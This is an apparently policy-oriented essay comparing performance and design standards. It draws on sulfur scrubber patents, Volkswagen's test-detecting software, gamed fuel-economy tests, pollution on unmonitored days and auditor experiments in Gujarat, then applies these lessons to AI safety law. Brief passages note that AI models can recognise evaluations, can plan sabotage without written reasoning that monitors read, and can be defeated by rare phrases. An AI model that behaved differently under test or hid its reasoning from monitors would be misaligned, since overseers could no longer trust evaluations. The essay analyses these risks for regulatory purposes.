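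The older patents did save money, each cutting a scrubber's running costs by about $4,100 a year. At 71 patents a year, that adds up to about $290,000, or nearly 10% of the average running cost of $3.05 million. Popp regards these savings as mainly a gain for the firms, unless the firms passed them on through lower electricity prices. But cheaper scrubbers make it easier for a legislature to tighten the rules later.

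The scrubbers themselves show the same pattern:

| Rule the plant faced | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither federal rule (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 11 (33%) |
| 1971 rule | 80 | 44 | 23 | 13 (16%) |
| 1979 rule | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 (17%) |
| 1990 law | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 (85%) |

The rows for 1971 and 1979 are the closest these data come to comparing a performance standard with a design standard. Almost the same share of scrubbers removed more than 90% under both, as the example of the three inventors would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the technology was younger in the 1970s and many plants also had to obey state rules.

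The jump after 1990 partly reflects which plants bought scrubbers. A utility that could comply cheaply with low-sulfur coal no longer needed one, so those that still bought scrubbers tended to want high removal rates. The law also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment with a removal rate of at least 90%. Of the 154 earlier scrubbers, 15 were already in Popp's top category, which starts at about 95%. The permits may therefore have changed what utilities bought more than what inventors could make.

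Popp tested one version of this objection by assuming that patents take 17 years to have their full effect, so that inventions from the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s. The older patents still made almost no difference to removal. The estimate for the newer patents is more doubtful because their weighted total starts at zero and grows through the 1990s, so the estimate could also include the effect of anything else that improved scrubbers during the decade.

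### The case for the older rules

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studies the same technology and gives the rules before 1990 much more credit for innovation. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year, although the federal government had paid for research since the 1950s. After 1970, the number never fell below 76. It was highest in 1978, 1979 and 1992, close to when new laws passed, and in 1988, when many people expected a bill to pass.

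The timing of laws and expected laws explains 64% of the year-to-year variation in the better targeted of the two sets of patents. In the broader set it explains 39%, while public research spending explains only 4%. The researchers chose which years counted as a response to each law, which probably inflates the percentages for laws. But the rise from 4 patents to 76 doesn't depend on that choice.

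Much of the improvement came from running scrubbers rather than from inventing them. Early ones clogged so badly that workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. As utilities gained experience, they hired chemical engineers and trained specialist operators. Operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The capital cost of a new scrubber halved over about twenty years. Most of these gains came before 1990, and the best scrubbers were removing 95% of the sulfur dioxide by 1989.

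The 1979 rule also changed which technologies inventors worked on. Patents on cleaning coal before burning it fell steeply, because cleaned coal could no longer satisfy the rule for new plants. Work on dry scrubbers, which are cheaper than wet scrubbers and remove 80–90% of sulfur dioxide, grew in the 1980s. The permits then ended the expected market for dry scrubbers, because utilities could comply more cheaply by using low-sulfur coal at most plants and wet scrubbers at a few.

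Popp agrees with Taylor and colleagues that patenting did not rise once the permits arrived. Popp attributes this to compliance turning out to be cheap. Analysts had expected permits to cost $250 to $350 a ton at first, but the price soon approached $100, and railway deregulation had made low-sulfur coal cheaper to transport. In the earlier example, the cleaner scrubber is worth about $1 million a year when permits cost $300 but only $350,000 when they cost $100.

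Other permit markets had similar results. Calel writes in *Adopt or Innovate* that markets for sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and ozone-depleting substances cut emissions mainly by spreading existing techniques. Berkeley Lab, summarising later work by Taylor, reports that permit prices were lower than expected and that a large stock of permits was unused, particularly in the sulfur dioxide market. Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012) concludes that governments should resist pressure to issue too many permits.

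The permits may have succeeded even with fewer patents, because society saves the cost of inventing something if coal from another mine solves the problem. But fewer patents weaken the usual argument that flexible rules encourage innovation, because a firm with many cheap ways to comply has less need for a new one. A rule's strictness seems to matter at least as much for innovation as whether it lets firms choose their method.

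Neither study directly compares design standards with performance standards. Popp calls the rules before 1990 "command and control", while Taylor and colleagues call them performance standards, and the 1979 rule fits both descriptions. Coglianese attributes the shortage of research on performance standards partly to the lack of a clear way to classify rules, which this disagreement illustrates. Both studies also concern a gas that instruments can measure in a chimney. New Zealand's performance-based building code also allowed many new wall systems, a lot of which leaked.

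### Exemptions for old plants

A strict rule that applies only to new plants can keep old ones in use longer. The federal standards of 1971 and 1979 applied only to new or substantially modified plants, because Congress worried about the cost of adding equipment to existing ones. This gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running rather than build replacements that would need scrubbers. Taylor and colleagues report that, as a result, the 1979 rule led to fewer scrubber orders than expected.

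In 1985, fifteen years after the Clean Air Act of 1970, the 263 dirtiest old units still emitted about 9.3 million tons of sulfur dioxide, about half of what all US power plants had emitted in 1980. Even a perfect scrubber for new plants would not have reduced these emissions. The figure doesn't show how many of the old units would have closed under a rule that covered all plants, since state rules and fuel prices also affected those decisions.

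The exemption for old plants is a problem with the rule's coverage, so a performance standard with the same exemption would have the same effect. The exemption also makes the market for inventions smaller. The permits avoided this by covering old plants.

### Limits that nobody can meet yet

A technology-forcing limit is one that firms can't meet with proven technology. It offers inventors a large reward, because the whole industry will need whatever works. It also gives the industry a strong reason to fight the limit in court.

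US sulfur dioxide policy helped the scrubber industry grow during the 1970s. A 1970 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air quality standards without considering whether they were technically or economically feasible. In 1971, only three commercial scrubber units were operating at US power plants. The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen over the decade.

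In 1972 the states submitted their plans for meeting the air quality standards. Nearly all the plans required continuous reductions, so utilities couldn't cut emissions only when the weather was bad. The utilities fought this requirement in court until they lost in the Supreme Court in 1976. They also challenged the 1971 standard for new plants, arguing that nobody had adequately demonstrated scrubbers. The Environmental Protection Agency's research spending on sulfur dioxide rose to a peak in 1975, partly because the agency wanted proof that would stand up in court.

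The same thing may have happened with nitrogen oxides, another group of pollutants from power stations. A review that Hounshell co-wrote uses patents from Japan, Germany and the United States to argue that new pollution controls appeared only after governments set strict rules.

The incentive to innovate also depends on who does the inventing. Popp mentions that a regulator may respond to a better device by tightening the standard, which would discourage a utility from developing one. A company that sells scrubbers would welcome the tighter standard, because every utility would then need its product. Frontier developers mostly resemble a utility that designs its own scrubbers. If a developer finds a costly way to make models safer, the regulator might require it the following year, which discourages the developer from looking for one. A separate company that sells monitoring or security tools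 would have a reason to develop better ones, because a stricter standard would increase demand for them.

### How quickly would an AI rule go out of date?

The best argument against design standards for AI is that safety methods change much faster than scrubbers did. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, warned in 2024 that technology-specific approaches "can quickly become outdated" (quoted in Yoo, 2026, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*). The Commission was opposing mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, which the government later shelved.

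A recent example supports the warning. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. A law passed that February might reasonably have required a bug bounty as the best method available. Less than eight months later, by Anthropic's own assessment, an automated system could match the method the law required. A bounty would still have had some value, because outsiders don't answer to the developer.

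Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is a larger example. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes how models think at different levels of detail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

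Lindsey gives reasons that a legislature would have struggled to foresee. Developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. But newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Developers have also had to investigate and explain incidents that include cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

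Suppose a 2024 law had required every frontier developer to run a research programme that breaks its models down into interpretable components, and to report each year what share it had explained. Developers could still have worked on monitors, but they would have had to keep scarce researchers on the required programme. Regulators would have hired staff who could judge that programme, and everyone would have focused on raising the annual percentage.

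Some people might want a law to do this. A company under pressure from recent incidents may neglect research that takes ten years to produce results, and a legal duty could protect that research. Lindsey's update shows only that one leading team now thinks other work is more urgent, not that the earlier aim was wrong. But a legislature that wants long-term research could fund it without prescribing one approach to every developer.

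Performance standards can also go out of date, because the tests they rely on can. For example, a law might require developers to catch 95% of attempted sabotage in tests where a monitor reads the model's written reasoning. Developers could choose which monitor to use, but if the next model plans sabotage without writing anything down, the test will no longer cover the behaviour that matters.

Some prescriptions should also last much longer than others. A rule that two employees must approve any copy of a model's weights depends little on how the model works. It could remain useful through several generations of models, so the argument from obsolescence is fairly weak against it. That argument is strong against a rule about how to interpret a network, because such a rule depends on the current state of research.

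Supporters of design standards reply that a law can include an equivalence clause, which lets a firm use a different method if it shows that the method is as good as the prescribed one, or can set a date for reviewing the prescribed method. Taylor and colleagues suggest revisiting standards about every five years, partly because inventors who expect a stricter standard have a reason to keep working.

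The history of scrubbers gives some reason to doubt that scheduled reviews keep standards up to date. According to Popp, the Clean Air Act required a review of the standards for new plants every four years. Yet the 90% requirement of 1979 lasted until Congress repealed it in 1990, by which time the best scrubbers were removing 95%. For AI, even a five-year review held on time would be slow, since five years is about eight times as long as Anthropic took to automate its search for weaknesses. An agency that could update technical rules without a new law might keep up better.

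Under an equivalence clause, a developer doesn't have to wait for a review, but it must show that its alternative is as good as the required measure. That would be manageable for two locks or two access controls, but much harder for Anthropic's old and new interpretability programmes, because a regulator would first need a way to measure how much safety each provides.

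## How do firms evade each kind of rule, and what helps where enforcement is weak?

A firm can evade a performance standard by improving its test result without improving what the test is supposed to measure, as Celotex did when it added fire-resistant boards to a test wall. It can evade a design standard by filing the required documents without doing the work they describe, or by buying the required equipment and not running it. Ships' crews, for example, pumped oily water around an approved separator. The best-documented case of cheating on a test comes from the car industry, because researchers could later read the software that did it.

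### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

The US limit on nitrogen oxides from cars is a performance standard with a published test. A technician runs the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, a manufacturer seeking approval sent the Environmental Protection Agency its own test results with a signed statement. It also had to describe and justify any feature that could turn down the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or similar signals. The performance standard already came with a ban on one kind of design, the "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. The agency refused to approve cars that had one.

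The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* dates the scheme to 2006, when Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits. They realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. Part of the difficulty was that feeding some exhaust back into the engine, one good way to reduce nitrogen oxides, produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000.

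Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the cheating software from the engine computer's code and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. In the version they describe most fully, it worked like this:

1. When the driver started the car, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all of them were within set ranges, as they usually were, the car began in test mode.
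2. The software then compared the distance the car had covered with the time that had passed. It held pairs of curves, each marking the most and least distance a car could have covered at any moment of a known test.
3. A car on an ordinary road soon strayed outside every pair of curves. The software then ruled out a test and switched to road mode.
4. In road mode, the engine computer used different settings for fuel injection and for the amount of exhaust it fed back. Emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

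Volkswagen's software didn't have to recognise tests accurately, as long as it didn't mistake a test for ordinary driving, which would make the car fail the test. When it mistook ordinary driving for a test, the car ran cleanly for a while and the filter got a little dirtier. The designers therefore made test mode the default, and the software left it only when it detected signs that the car wasn't being tested.

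Under this default, parts began to fail around 2012, and the engineers suspected that cars were spending too long in test mode. In 2014 they reversed the default, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second was enough to rule out some of the tests. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

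Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned their study, which came out in March 2014. Volkswagen employees responded with false technical explanations for more than 18 months.

Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion came on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, for a total of about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 affected cars sold in the United States. Nobody at the company could have known this sum in 2006, but someone who had known it might still have gone ahead, because at a 5% chance of discovery the expected cost would have been $1,700 a car. The cheating covered eight model years, so a low estimate of that chance would have seemed plausible for most of the period.

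Volkswagen was not the first company to do this. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the air conditioning was on, and technicians ran the official test with it off. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes a similar dispute in the 1990s over truck engines whose computers allegedly changed the fuel mix after some time on the road. The manufacturers denied using defeat devices but settled. The article's author, Cary Coglianese, concludes that a performance standard "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes".

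A regulator could instead inspect the software, but an automated search finds only the kind of defeat device it was written to find. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for curves matching known tests. They ran it on more than 900 versions from the Volkswagen group, and it flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of them, taking less than two minutes for a typical version. The same researchers found a much simpler device by hand in the Fiat 500X, although Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. The car cleaned its nitrogen oxide catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is about as long as standard tests last. The program would have missed this device because it used a timer instead of curves.

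A design standard would probably not have stopped Volkswagen either, because the cars had the emission equipment and an inspector looking for it would have found it. A catalytic converter works once it is installed, but a system that feeds exhaust back into the engine also has to be operated, and Volkswagen had programmed the computer that operated it.

### Tested and real fuel use

Carmakers can also do well on a test without breaking any clear rule. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the European fuel consumption test. The test began to matter much more in 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The EU phased in the limit until 2015, and several countries also began to tax cars according to their test results. No manufacturer met the limit when the EU announced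 it, and one that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the cars' actual fuel use with records from a Dutch company that issues payment cards for fuel. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they bought fuel. The records contain about 24 million usable transactions by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. The researchers compared each car's fuel use per kilometre with its official rating.

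Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than their official rating, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. The official figure fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

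Most of the cars in the sample are company cars. Employers usually pay for the fuel, so these drivers may accelerate harder than most. That could explain why the gap is large, but it would explain the growth only if driving habits also changed with the year of the car. The gap still rises by 34 to 41 percentage points after adjusting for the model, the distance driven, the date or the car's age. It grew at all ten carmakers with the most data.

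Some carmakers used simple methods, such as taping over the seams of the test car, removing its mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflating its tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid them from submitting a modified car. Independent laboratories ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them.

A regulator can't count on customers to report this kind of evasion, though it might count on neighbours to report a shop that opens on a forbidden day. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that buyers gained from the evasion overall, even if they believed the ratings, because cheating on the test costs less than redesigning a car and some of the saving lowers the price. The extra carbon dioxide harms everyone else. Honest competitors have a reason to complain, but also a reason to join in. In the simulations, the policy roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming the test while the others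 stayed honest.

### Dirtier air when nobody is measuring

Governments game performance standards too. The US Clean Air Act requires every county to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. A county that exceeds them may lose federal money for roads, and its factories face stricter rules. Measuring particles takes a lot of manual work, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure only one day in six, on dates it publishes a year in advance.

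Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate air pollution on the five days out of six when monitors were off. Across 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The pattern did not appear at sites that measured every day, and it disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

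Most of the 1.6% average gap between monitored and unmonitored days came from counties at risk of exceeding the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. When a county's pollution in the previous month had been above that level, the gap was more than 7%. A county with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7% less on monitored days would record just under 15, and it would comply if it could keep this up for the three years over which the agency averages the results.

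Individual factories seldom know how close their county is to the limit, so Zou looked for signs that local governments were involved. Many issue warnings on high-pollution days that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to do so when monitoring was scheduled. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't be the whole explanation, but they show that some officials considered the monitoring schedule.

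More frequent measurement seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the average gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Daily measurement costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so switching all of the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily measurement would cost about $12 million more a year. An unpredictable schedule could remove the opportunity without more measurements, though the agency chose fixed dates partly because random ones are harder to administer.

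The people who run a monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors tended to miss samples on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days, and they found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors didn't raise suspicion, but a missing reading is worth investigating when the operator had reason to expect bad air.

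### Required equipment and paper audits in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must meet both a design standard, which requires them to install pollution control equipment, and a performance standard, which limits the concentration of pollutants in their exhaust. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that among large coal-burning plants around the city of Surat, compliance with the limit was only 66% before the study's experiment began, so requiring the equipment had clearly not been enough to keep emissions within the limit.

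We can't tell from that figure what went wrong inside the plants. Some operators may have switched the equipment off to save money, while others may have maintained it badly or bought equipment that was too small. An inspector who only checks that a filter exists could not tell these plants from clean ones. Greenstone and colleagues mention a related problem in Chile's permit market for boilers, where a plant earned nothing by running a filter because the filter did not change the boiler's capacity.

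Gujarat's environmental audits also show paperwork replacing practice. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission an audit every year. The auditors are supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and have a laboratory analyse the samples. But the plant chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and that some people said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 (about $200). The price was often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had presumably made them up.

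The court had anticipated trouble and set rules for the auditors. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. These were mostly design standards for auditing, and a team could satisfy the rules on degrees, team size and number of plants without measuring anything. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, but lost.

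### An experiment with auditors' incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to commission audits from private firms and randomly chose half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
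- Independent technicians repeated some of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, technicians also made unannounced visits to some of those plants, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

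Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just below it, perhaps because a much lower reading would have looked odd. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

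The plants responded to the better reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had less to fear from an honest auditor.

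Auditors visit many plants, so even a 20% chance of a back-check on each visit adds up. If the chances are independent, an auditor who fakes the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of at least one back-check. A regulator with few inspectors therefore has good reason to check the auditors instead of the factories, as long as auditors want to stay in business.

We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped by itself. Copying only the cheapest part would be risky. An auditor with a flat fee from a central fund and no back-checks could take the fee without visiting the plant. If the plant still chose the auditor, back-checks would have to deter false reports enough to outweigh the business that an honest auditor might lose.

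The results also depended on existing penalties. Owners of the dirtiest plants feared better reports because the regulator sometimes closed plants or cut off their water and electricity. Honest audits would probably have changed much less in a place where officials never acted on bad reports.

### Continuous monitors and a pollution market

Even an honest auditor measures a plant on only a few days a year. In a later trial around Surat, the regulator ordered 318 large plants to install instruments that continuously record particles in the chimney. Greenstone and colleagues then randomly put 162 of them into a permit market and left the other 156 under the usual rules. The regulator capped the total mass of particles that plants in the market could emit. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, any plant without enough permits to cover its emissions paid a fine that rose with the shortfall.

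The trial ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break for a Covid lockdown. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than those outside it. The researchers estimate that the market also cut the cost of reaching any given level of emissions by 11%, because plants that could reduce emissions cheaply made more of the reductions. They estimate that the health benefits were at least 25 times the costs.

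Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, compared with 66% compliance under the old limits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a high-emitting plant can comply with a market by buying permits, which a limit on its own chimney doesn't allow. The fall in emissions is better evidence than the difference in compliance rates.

The plants in the comparison group had the same monitors. Under India's usual system, a regulator can use readings from continuous monitors to help decide where to send inspectors, but not as the legal basis for a penalty. In the market, the readings determined what each plant owed. The regulator fined a couple of plants that fell short in the first period, which gave the others a reason to take the rules seriously. A monitor apparently does less good if nobody can use its readings against the plant.

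But this does not cleanly test whether monitors can make an ordinary performance standard work. The market also limited the total mass of particles instead of their concentration, added trading and proportional fines, and set a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old limits. A third group with monitors, an individual limit and automatic fines would have been a direct test. The theory suggests that such a group would have cut pollution too, probably at a higher cost.

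The monitors also sometimes failed to send data, and the 20–30% range reflects different ways of estimating what the plants emitted at those times. A regulator needs a rule for missing readings, because a plant can save money by unplugging its monitor if they count as zero. Counting them as high readings gives the plant a reason to repair the monitor quickly.

Gujarat has since begun to set up a second market in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. In the same article, Karthik Ganesan, a researcher at a New Delhi think tank, warns that such markets need extensive staff training and investment and may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

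### Who controls the instrument?

Automatic instruments remove one way to cheat, which is writing down a false number. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, examines this in China, where local officials had reasons to make their air look clean. Zou cites the study as evidence that local governments may hide true pollution levels from the national regulator. If a city's readings jump when its monitors become automatic, and satellites show no change in the air, somebody probably altered the earlier readings.

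Someone still has to maintain the instruments. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies the companies that China assigns to run monitoring stations. The assignments don't depend on a city's economy or environment, and companies don't run stations in their home cities, so this resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. But a city can give its assigned company other business. The study finds a clear drop in recorded air pollution around the time a city signs such a contract. Cleaner air could explain the drop, but the timing suggests that the assessed party can still have a way to pay the assessor even when a central authority chooses the assessor.

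### Which remedy fits which kind of evasion?

The table covers whether three remedies would have worked against four of the cases. The answers are inferences, except that the Gujarat experiment tested the first two remedies together on audits.

| Case | Someone else chooses and pays the tester | Unannounced checks | Continuous measurement in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | No, if the tester runs the published test | Only if the check differs from the published test | Yes |
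| Pollution on unmonitored days | No, if the dates stay public | Yes | Yes |
| False audits in Gujarat | Yes, with back-checks | Yes | Yes, if the plant can't alter the readings |
| Bypassed separators on ships | No, if the inspector stays in port | Only at sea | Only if the crew can't pump around the instrument |

An official who tested a randomly chosen Volkswagen on the rollers without warning would have seen a clean result, because the car's software recognised the test from its content. The road measurements worked because they didn't follow the published series of speeds. Volkswagen's settlement accordingly required the company to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment. Some AI models can also recognise tests, so an unannounced evaluation made of familiar questions would have the same weakness.

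Unpredictable tests are harder for laboratories to repeat and to apply equally to every manufacturer, which is partly why carmakers and regulators agreed on a published cycle. A firm that fails a secret test can fairly ask whether its competitors faced an easier one. A regulator can keep the published test for approval and use varied checks afterwards to find products that behave differently, but it then has to decide how large a difference counts as a violation.

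Independent payment and unannounced checks can support design standards as well. A back-checker can visit a factory at night to see whether the filter is running, or ask an auditor's client whether anyone came. Neither check requires measuring pollution. Continuous measurement is harder to use, because an instrument must be able to record something that closely tracks the harm. Where that is possible, continuous measurement can make a performance standard workable with few inspectors, provided that the readings have legal force and the firm doesn't control the instrument. It suits particles from a chimney, which are released every hour, but a monitor that detects only rare disasters may record nothing for years, even at an unsafe plant.

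## Can AI safety outcomes be measured well enough to set a legal limit?

A law could limit the harm that AI models cause, how often they fail in tests, what dangerous things they can do, or the estimated risk of a disaster. The table gives a hypothetical rule for each.

| Limit on | Hypothetical rule | What an inspector measures | What separates this from the final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No cyberattack by the model may do more than $10 million of damage | The damage | Nothing, but the measurement comes too late |
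| Failure rate | The model may help with at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests | Its answers to a sample of requests | Real requests may differ from the sample, and most help leads to no attack |
| Capability | The model may solve at most half of a set of weapon-design problems | What it can do when testers push it | Someone must want a weapon, get past the safeguards and build it |
| Estimated risk | The model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year | Experts' estimates | Nothing if the estimates are right, but nobody can check them |

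A limit on harm can work for damage that happens often enough to be counted, but it is little more than a general duty when the harm is a catastrophe.

A legal limit on a model's capabilities would ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. A capability limit would treat the two alike, although selling Mythos to everyone would be much riskier. Capability tests therefore seem better suited to deciding when a developer must add safeguards than to deciding when to ban a model.

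A limit on the failure rate is the closest equivalent to an emission limit, and whether an inspector can check it depends mostly on how low the limit is.

### How many clean trials does a low limit need?

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

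(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the model fails less than 1% of the time. Verifying a lower limit takes proportionally more trials.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time for one copy at a trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
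| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Three million trials are less of an obstacle for AI than for cars, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. At one minute per trial, 10,000 copies would finish in five hours. But each answer also has to be graded, often by another AI model. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs six million trials. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people have to check 3,000 false alarms for every three million trials.

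When the limit is very low, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million and testers run three million trials. If they find no failures, the developer has shown that it complies. The regulator can show a violation with the same confidence only if the testers find seven or more failures. With one to six, neither side can prove its case. A developer that must prove compliance therefore needs a model much safer than the limit. To have a 95% chance of passing with no failures, the model can fail no more than about once in 58 million trials.

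### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, whose probability of failure on a flight of one to ten hours must typically be at most 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the formula above requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, with a one in a billion chance of failure in ten hours. At that rate, one machine would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 machines would take an average of 114 years.

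They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. For a program from an earlier experiment, this method predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to show up.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than would be expected if failures were independent, apparently because people who write the same program find the same parts hard.

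AI developers also combine safeguards. A model may refuse a dangerous request, a filter may block the answer, and a monitor may alert the staff. If each misses 1% of attacks independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But a request in an unusual language or code might get past all three, especially if the developer built the filter and the monitor from the same model. A regulator should therefore be wary of a low failure rate that a developer calculated by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates, and ask for tests of the whole system.

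Butler and Finelli's conclusion doesn't apply to all software. They calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing in their example if each test took a tenth of a second, though they consider this optimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A limit of one failure in 1,000 requests is modest in this sense, and testers could check it in an afternoon if the trials were a fair sample of real use.

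### Attackers and new uses

Attackers make the sample unrepresentative because they search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Suppose an odd phrase always defeats a model's safeguards, but ordinary users type it in only one of every ten million conversations. A test of three million ordinary conversations has a 74% chance of missing it. The first attacker who finds the phrase can then keep using it and tell others.

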